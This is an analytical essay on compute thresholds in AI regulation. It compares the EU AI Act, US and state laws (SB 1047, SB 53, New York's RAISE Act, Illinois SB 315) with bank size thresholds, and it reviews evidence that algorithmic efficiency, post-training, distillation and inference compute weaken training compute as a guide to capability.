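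Unlike the EU, whose Recital 111 includes compute used to improve a model after its main training, Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. Developers often adjust the same model many times and would otherwise have to keep recalculating. This later training usually added about 1% to the total, and rarely more than 14%, but it could improve a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above the US threshold. Heim and Koessler would allow for this by setting a lower threshold, which works only if the gains from later training are similar across models and don't grow much over time.

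### The objections of Hooker and Cohere

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised the thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises these criticisms for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it had a commercial interest in the rules, but readers can check its main arguments against published research.

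Cohere argues that compute is an unstable guide to capability, because better data, new designs and improvements after training can make a model more capable without much more compute. One of its weaker examples is that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. A graphics chip performs far more operations per second than a processor core, so using fewer chips doesn't show that the task took fewer operations.

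Cohere also points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is good evidence against judging models by parameter count, but the gap in training compute may be narrower. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A model of Falcon's size would take as many operations to train on about 670 billion tokens. Cohere's broader objection is still sound, since Heim and Koessler accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They expected this to make compute a weaker measure gradually, and developments since 2024 have tested that expectation.

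Cohere's second objection is that capability is a poor guide to risk. A model that searches historical records can do little damage, while a similar one that summarises patients' notes could do a lot. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without asking whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a loose live wire. Heim and Koessler reply that other rules should deal with risks that depend on use, and that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Their reply defends the EU better than the United States, because the EU regulates AI in hiring and education in the same act that sets its compute threshold, while Congress had passed nothing comparable.

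Hooker and Cohere also questioned the choice of numbers. Neither government had published an analysis showing that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, just as no surviving calculation supports the $50 billion bank threshold. The closest Cohere found to a justification was a European Commission statement that the capabilities of models above its threshold "are not yet well enough understood". Heim and Koessler accept that the thresholds are precautionary. In their account, the EU chose to cover the most advanced existing models, such as GPT-4, while the US chose to cover only models larger than any known at the time.

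Regulators need to know why they chose a threshold to judge when to change it. A threshold meant to identify models that nobody understands yet should rise as developers train larger models and the older ones become familiar. It should fall if the aim is to catch a particular dangerous ability, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. Heim and Koessler describe pressures in both directions, and both laws let officials change the numbers. The US order left the timing and method to the Commerce Department. The AI Act directs the Commission to take account of better algorithms and hardware, but Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware only lets more companies reach the threshold and doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of compute any riskier.

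Cohere warned that developers would game the thresholds too. A company that trained a biology model with 10^24 operations could avoid reporting it in the US by making biological sequences a minority of the training data. Only the general threshold would then apply, and it was a hundred times higher than the model's total. Heim and Koessler argue that evasion makes a model weaker, but their argument doesn't cover this case, because the company would change the mix of data rather than the amount of compute.

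Cohere proposed revising compute thresholds rather than abolishing them. It suggested clearer counting rules, additional criteria such as the number of people affected, and thresholds that move, for example by covering the models with the highest scores on regularly updated tests. A moving threshold would avoid relying on an outdated number, but nobody can know a model's score before training it. A developer could also deliberately make a model score badly. And some models would always be in the top group, even if none were dangerous.

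### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to adopt a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill therefore used compute and cost to decide which safeguards were compulsory. Heim and Koessler advise against doing this, except for a few precautions.

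The cost condition would have protected smaller companies and also raised the compute threshold over time. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26. They also cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations two years later, so a developer could train a model with twice as much compute and still be exempt. As chips became cheaper, the rules would cover fewer companies but exempt more powerful models.

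A company that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a covered model would have become responsible for a new one. This was high by 2024 standards. Even 14% of 10^26 operations, near the top of what developers were using for later training, is less than half the threshold.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Cohere's argument was similar, and the performance of the smaller Llama 3 models gives the objection some support.

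However, the objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones does not fully justify a veto. Lawmakers could add a way to cover dangerous small models, as the EU did, and rejecting the bill left both large and small models without its safeguards. The objection is a reason not to rely on size alone for compulsory safety measures. Under the bill, the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold would have had no duties, and officials would have had no report to alert them.

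### Designation and the Fed's discretion

The EU and the Federal Reserve both combine automatic thresholds with discretion over what lies below them.

| | AI Act | US bank rules after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The law applies the stricter duties by default | above 10^25 operations | from $250 billion in assets |
| Officials can extend them to | general-purpose models below the threshold | groups with $100 billion to $250 billion |
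| What officials consider | capabilities, size, data, users | capital structure, riskiness, complexity, activities, size |
| Exceptions for individual cases | the provider can argue for one | the Fed refused to offer them in its categories |

The Fed used its discretion in advance by writing one set of rules for every banking group in Category IV. A bank approaching $100 billion could look up its future duties, and no examiner had to decide whether they should apply to it. The Commission has to decide separately on each model it designates. This lets it act on a model at 10^24 operations, whereas the Fed could not add enhanced standards for banks below $100 billion, which included SVB at the end of 2019. But the US experience with designating individual insurers and other non-banks is not encouraging, since there were few designations and most had ended by 2017.

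The Commission also has less information about models below its threshold than the Fed has about smaller banks. The Fed can follow a growing bank through its quarterly reports. Providers of smaller AI models must keep technical documentation, but they don't have to notify the Commission of each model's compute. The Commission may learn of a dangerous model through a formal alert from its scientific panel, or it may not find out until the model is in use.

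The two kinds of exception to the AI Act's threshold also place the work on different parties. A provider that wants to escape the presumption has to gather the evidence, and it has the data and a reason to do so. The Commission has to build the case for designating a smaller model, although the provider understands the model better and would usually prefer to avoid the stricter rules.

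## 2024-2026: How changes in AI development weaken the compute measure

Heim and Koessler expected better training methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and capability. Since 2024, developers have also relied more on improvements that add little or nothing to a model's total training compute. These include letting the model compute for longer when it answers, giving it more reinforcement learning after the main training, training it on the outputs of stronger models, and connecting it to tools. Researchers have measured some of these gains fairly carefully and others hardly at all.

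### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it for training, determines how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better model designs, cleaner data and better training procedures all reduce that amount. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognises objects in photographs, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

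Language models have improved faster. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3× a year, so a developer needed only a third of the previous year's compute for the same performance. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a way to compare old and new models, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

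C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k shows how much capability extra compute adds when the methods and data stay the same, and b shows how good the methods and data are. To find k, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

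e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The estimated gain is 5× a year using only the first Llama generation, 4× using only Llama 2 and 20× using only Llama 3.1. In the Llama 3.1 generation, extra compute added less capability, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× (no gain) to 50×.

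Scher (2025) gives the highest of the three estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists on its website. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median gain across the levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×.

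| Estimate | What it is based on | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× after an update |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability scale, with k from three Llama generations | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | least compute used at each score level, 2023–2025 | 16× or about 60× | Scher's overall guess is 20×, from 2× to 200× |

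The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, the source of many recent gains. Scher includes those gains, as well as models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their main analysis, although according to Scher, including them barely changed the results.

The method probably matters more. Ho and colleagues also tried an approach much like Scher's and got a median of 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. They considered it unreliable and put it in an appendix. Fitting a line through the models that used the least compute favours models whose compute has been underestimated. The line can also start from an unusually inefficient model. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, and a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it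 with far less compute. The estimated gain at that level was about 30,000× a year, but it is implausible that training methods improved tenfold in a week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that newer models are also better prepared for the particular benchmarks in the index, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews all three estimates and reaches a similar position. Its author's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

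Other sources point to lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× by Gundlach and colleagues. The 3× estimate comes from the falling price of running models rather than from training, so its agreement with the 2024 estimate may be partly a coincidence.

Efficiency may not improve at the same rate for models of every size. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at large scale, the biggest developers gain the most from them, and efficiency may improve faster near 10^25 operations than near 10^22. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18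 operations, so it is quite uncertain whether their results hold for models large enough to be regulated.

### How far a fixed threshold slips

Suppose that some level of performance would have taken 10^26 operations with the methods of October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order. Three years later, the compute needed would be:

at 3× a year: 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

at 6× a year: 10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

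Both results are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the original figure was ten times above it.

| Gain per year | Compute needed in October 2026 | Against 10^25 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (doubling every 16 months) | 2.1 × 10^25 | above | 4.4 years |
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | above | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | below | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | below | 1.3 years |
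| 16× | 2.4 × 10^22 | below | 10 months |

The compute needed for this performance stays above the EU threshold for three years only at the slowest rates. The top row uses the old figure for image recognition, which still appears in policy debates. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold of 10^26 will miss models that are as powerful as today's but take less compute. It supports the warning with a doubling time of 16 months, so it probably understates the problem. The bottom row deserves more scepticism, because it implies that a developer could now reach that performance with less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and because Scher has less than a year of data for most score levels.

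According to Heim and Koessler, the EU meant its threshold to cover models such as GPT-4, but a newer model that does much better than GPT-4 on current tasks falls below it. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index Scher used, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, scores 65.9. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. The index favors newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023.

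A fixed bank threshold becomes stricter as prices and bank assets rise, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient as better training methods let models reach a given capability with less compute. The compute threshold may still cover more models each year if developers' training runs grow faster than their methods improve.

### Computing for longer at the time of the answer

Inference compute is the computation a trained model performs when it answers, and it grows with every token the model writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much as one that writes 100. Writing more reasoning, or producing many answers and selecting the best, can improve the result without adding to the training compute.

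*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) contains the best-known estimates of how far inference compute can replace training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request gives about the same performance as 100 times more training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue for longer, and 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. One likely reason is that answers in these fields are easy to check, so generating many attempts is worthwhile.

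These figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this exchange, and that the rate could differ between tasks. They also doubt that developers would rely on the exchange much to stay below a threshold, since a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

This cost deters a company with millions of customers more than it deters someone who needs a few good answers. Scher cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If a dangerous task costs that little, even a large increase in inference compute might not make it too expensive. Scher's critic replied that today's models are far from causing catastrophes so cheaply, and that the cost of inference does matter for ordinary commercial work.

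A model's capability depends partly on how much compute it uses to answer (inference compute), so the same training compute can yield several levels of capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasons at length before answering, and 41 when it doesn't. Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperforms the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model took about a tenth as much compute to train, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer. A regulator who looked only at training compute would miss that increase.

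*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, says the EU's threshold does not address inference. Adding inference compute to the total would be difficult because the developer cannot know before release how long customers will set the model to reason.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers train models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a program scores the result, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This is part of post-training, which includes all the adjustments a developer makes to a model after pretraining.

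Post-training used to add only about 1% to a model's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers found techniques around September 2024 that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data.

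Counting post-training compute, as the EU does, doesn't solve this problem. If the first model in that example had used 10^26 operations for pretraining and 10^24 for post-training, its total would be 1.01 × 10^26. The equally capable second model would total 1.1 × 10^25, about one-ninth as much.

OpenAI's models are the clearest case. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figures. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining.

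Yet GPT-5 is the better model. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The difference is about as large as a typical year of progress among leading models. It can also be expressed in compute, using their average value of k:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

With unchanged methods, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to match GPT-5. Some of the difference comes from GPT-5's longer reasoning rather than its training, and the uncertainty in k applies here too. But GPT-5 is clearly the more capable model even though it used less training compute, so a threshold between their training totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

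OpenAI had practical reasons to train the smaller model, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of that compute goes to experiments, so it does not appear in any model's training total.

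GPT-5 doesn't show that larger training runs have stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as predicted. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4.5, which came out two years after GPT-4 and should also have gained from better methods.

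The reversal may not last either. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next main model to need more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been increasing post-training compute, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and scaling it further would take as much additional compute as scaling pretraining. Training totals would then grow again, but they would still understate the capability of newer models relative to older ones, because the efficiency gain would remain.

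### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student needs less compute because it learns from what the teacher has already produced. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train.

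Such large savings are not typical. In an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, while another distilled model took 50 times less compute than its teacher model. They suggest a working estimate of up to tenfold savings from distillation and related techniques. A more precise estimate is hard to make because developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs.

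How much distillation lowers a model's compute total also depends on what counts as training compute. Suppose training a teacher model took 5 × 10^25 operations and training its student took 2 × 10^24. The student alone is below the EU's threshold, but including the teacher's compute brings its total to 5.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The higher figure better reflects where the student's abilities came from, but counting this way would also put a tiny student that learned only to sort emails above the threshold. And if the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took.

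A student model can reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but usually someone must have trained the teacher model first. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 operations cannot use distillation to reach capabilities beyond what 10^25 operations can produce. If a threshold covers the teacher, regulators have a chance to learn about its abilities before copies that need less compute appear. They get that chance only if the teacher's developer is subject to the same regulator and reports what it finds.

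### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it do more than answer a single prompt, such as search the web, run programs, keep notes or divide a long task into steps. A model that can run the code it writes, for example, can read the error messages and correct its mistakes. Cohere included tool use and access to outside documents among the ways to improve a model without more training compute.

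The evidence on the size of these gains is weaker than for the other changes. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual improvements made after pretraining, including tools and scaffolding, usually raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Epoch AI classifies this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ho and colleagues add that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffolding and the inference compute, so some apparent improvements in models may come from changes in the test setup.

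Scaffolding is also hard to regulate through the developer. Another company can build it months after the model's release, using only ordinary access to the model, so the developer cannot describe it in a report filed before training.

The gains from all these changes overlap, so multiplying them together would count some of them twice. Reinforcement learning helps largely because it teaches models to make good use of inference compute. Scher's estimate of efficiency already includes distillation, some post-training, and models that reason for longer.

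### What training compute still predicts

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) examines whether the leading developers owe their results to scale or to methods that others don't have. For the best-performing models, higher training compute explains 80% to 90% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all models, differences between companies explain 14% to 18% of the variation.

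Among smaller models, by contrast, Mertens found that some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. If a gap that large existed near the EU's threshold, one company could match another's model of 10^25 operations with about 1.6 × 10^23. The gap may be narrower near the threshold, where models are larger. Because developers can differ this much, estimates of efficiency gains should not assume, as some do, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

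Mertens's result for the best models seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but it fits within their range. On their scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 of those, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, compute would account for about 80% of the gain, which agrees with Mertens. Mertens also used a single benchmark, and compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 5,000 in the data. Compute will explain a great deal when it varies that much, but it may explain much less about two models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, which is the kind of difference that matters for a model near a threshold.

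Compute is still a good guide to which companies could produce the next major advance. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26. Better methods have not removed the advantage of having a lot of compute, partly because researchers need compute to find those methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A company with few chips can adopt a new method once others publish it, but is less likely to discover one.

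Other developers then catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* looks at open models that anyone can download and run on a personal computer. It concludes that the leading models' capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators early notice of a new capability if the first model with it is above the threshold. They would have months to test the model and prepare before similar models became common, many of them below the threshold.

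This makes compute more suitable for requiring developers to notify the government of unusually large training runs than for requiring them to secure or test every model with a certain dangerous ability. Notification depends only on knowing who is likely to develop such an ability first. The other duties depend on identifying every model that has it, and the evidence suggests that compute increasingly can't do that.

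Papers from 2026 mostly recommend keeping compute thresholds for a limited purpose. *Beyond Training* considers them useful for identifying potentially capable models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes assessing each model on several criteria and assigning it to the strictest tier that any of them indicates. High compute could move a model into a stricter tier, but a model that did badly in tests for dangerous capabilities would be placed in a stricter tier however little compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed threat to any policy based on compute, including controls on access to chips.

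Lowering the thresholds would again cover some of the missed models, but also many harmless ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign and found that current limits on access to compute would not prevent them. It also estimated the compute needed for ordinary work in business and research, including transcribing customers' calls, filtering spam and predicting the structure of proteins. It found that limits low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also seriously disrupt much of this work. The paper deals with limits on access rather than reporting rules, and filing a report is a much smaller burden than losing access to chips. But a reporting threshold set that low would also fail to separate models used for fraud from those used to filter spam.

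## 2025-2026: The compute lines now in force

Training compute became a less reliable guide to capability after 2024, but lawmakers kept using it. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to count compute under the AI Act. On September 29, 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use the same threshold of 10^26 operations and take effect in January 2027. The three state laws also have revenue criteria, which determine most of a company's obligations.

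### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks, so a very large model that only predicts protein structures would not count. The definition includes integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid it by training with whole-number arithmetic.

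A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

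Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. They must summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

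The law doesn't specify which tests or standards a framework must contain (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). An AI developer largely chooses its own tests and promises to carry them out, whereas the Fed sets the scenario for a bank's stress test.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in March 2026 copies most of this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement every two years naming their owners and contacts, and to pay part of the cost of administering the law. The office in charge will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

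The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and may see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

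| Law | Compute line | Second test | Duties triggered | Who may change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | above 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for most duties | all: transparency report, incidents within 15 days; large: framework, risk summaries | the Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | above 10^26 | the same | as in California, but incidents within 72 hours; large: also a disclosure statement | the legislature, advised by the new office |
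| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | above 10^26 | the same | as in New York; large: also a yearly audit (audit and framework from 2028) | the General Assembly, advised by the state emergency agency |
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 | none, but the Commission can designate smaller models | notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | the Commission |

Earlier drafts of SB 53 let California's attorney general rewrite the definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would have included the power to move the compute threshold. The final version leaves changes to the Legislature, much as Congress kept control of the $50 billion bank threshold.

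SB 53 also dropped the safeguards that the vetoed bill would have required before training began. California therefore makes little use of developers' ability to estimate compute in advance. Developers' transparency reports are due at release, so the state sees them no earlier than the public does. The quarterly summaries may provide some earlier warning, because they cover models used only internally. The EU gets earlier notice, because its two-week notification deadline can start before training does.

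### What counts towards the total

The state laws count compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations before release would therefore become a frontier model if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it.

The state laws don't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for training. The EU guidelines count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for generating training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method but could be 9 × 10^25 under the state laws, just below their threshold.

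| Computation | State laws | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counted | counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counted | counted |
| Generating synthetic data | not mentioned | counted |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | not mentioned | counted when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose |

Distillation makes a bigger difference. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission counts the larger model's compute toward a distilled model's total when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose. If the same approach applies at the 10^25 threshold, a student model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train would exceed it when distilled from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26. Under the state laws, the student's own compute would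 leave it far below the threshold.

New York's original act did cover such models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from another frontier model. The amended definition omits this clause, which was New York's main protection against developers using distillation to stay below the threshold.

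The rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) therefore treats companies that only host others' models or build applications on them as outside the definition. Illinois's shorter definition probably means the same thing, but it leaves more room to argue that the original developer's compute counts too.

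Under the EU guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

| Compute used by the modifier | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | not a new provider | not a frontier developer |
| 5 × 10^25 | a new provider | not a frontier developer |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | a new provider | a frontier developer |

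The European Commission usually requires a company that becomes the provider of a modified model to document only its own changes and new training data. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification.

Later training usually adds far less than a third of the original compute, so a modifier could make a model much more capable without becoming responsible for the result. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies that adapt a model would not have to comply.

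The rule also becomes stricter when the original developer keeps its compute secret. If the model has systemic risk and a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the modifier's limit is a third of 10^25. In the example above, the limit would fall from 4 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24, a twelfth as much.

The state laws have no numerical rule for when a developer's own update becomes a new model. They require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" but don't define "substantially". Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This lets a developer consider what an update does as well as how much compute it took, but it leaves the decision to the company that would have to write the report.

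### The revenue test

The California Legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Much of the cost of complying is fixed, as it is for banks, so writing a framework, assessing risks every quarter and paying an auditor would take a much larger share of a small company's budget. Revenue is also easier to establish than compute, at least at companies with audited accounts.

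But a small company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is at the frontier, at least by the law's compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs $70 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it had any customers. The revenue test exempts this company from most duties, although its model may be as dangerous as a large company's.

| | Frontier developer with $20 million in revenue | Frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue |
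|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | yes | yes |
| Incident reports | yes | yes |
| Safety framework and risk summaries | no | yes |
| Yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 | no | yes |
| State penalties for missing or false reports | no | yes |

The penalty limits in the last row weaken the duties that apply to small developers. California limits its civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, to large frontier developers. New York and the Illinois General Assembly also limited theirs to large frontier developers. A small developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under these provisions.

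California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But they may not know when that time comes, because small companies don't have to send the state their risk assessments.

The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it released its most powerful model early in 2027. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from a similar delay, since its stricter duties took effect after most of its growth. The delay for AI companies is shorter, usually less than a year, but they can release several models in that time.

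Few companies are likely to stay below $500 million in annual revenue on purpose. Some banks slowed their growth near $10 billion because crossing that line reduced their income and added paperwork. For an AI company at the revenue threshold, the largest penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, so turning away customers would usually cost more than complying. Splitting up the company wouldn't avoid the threshold either, since the test includes affiliates under common control.

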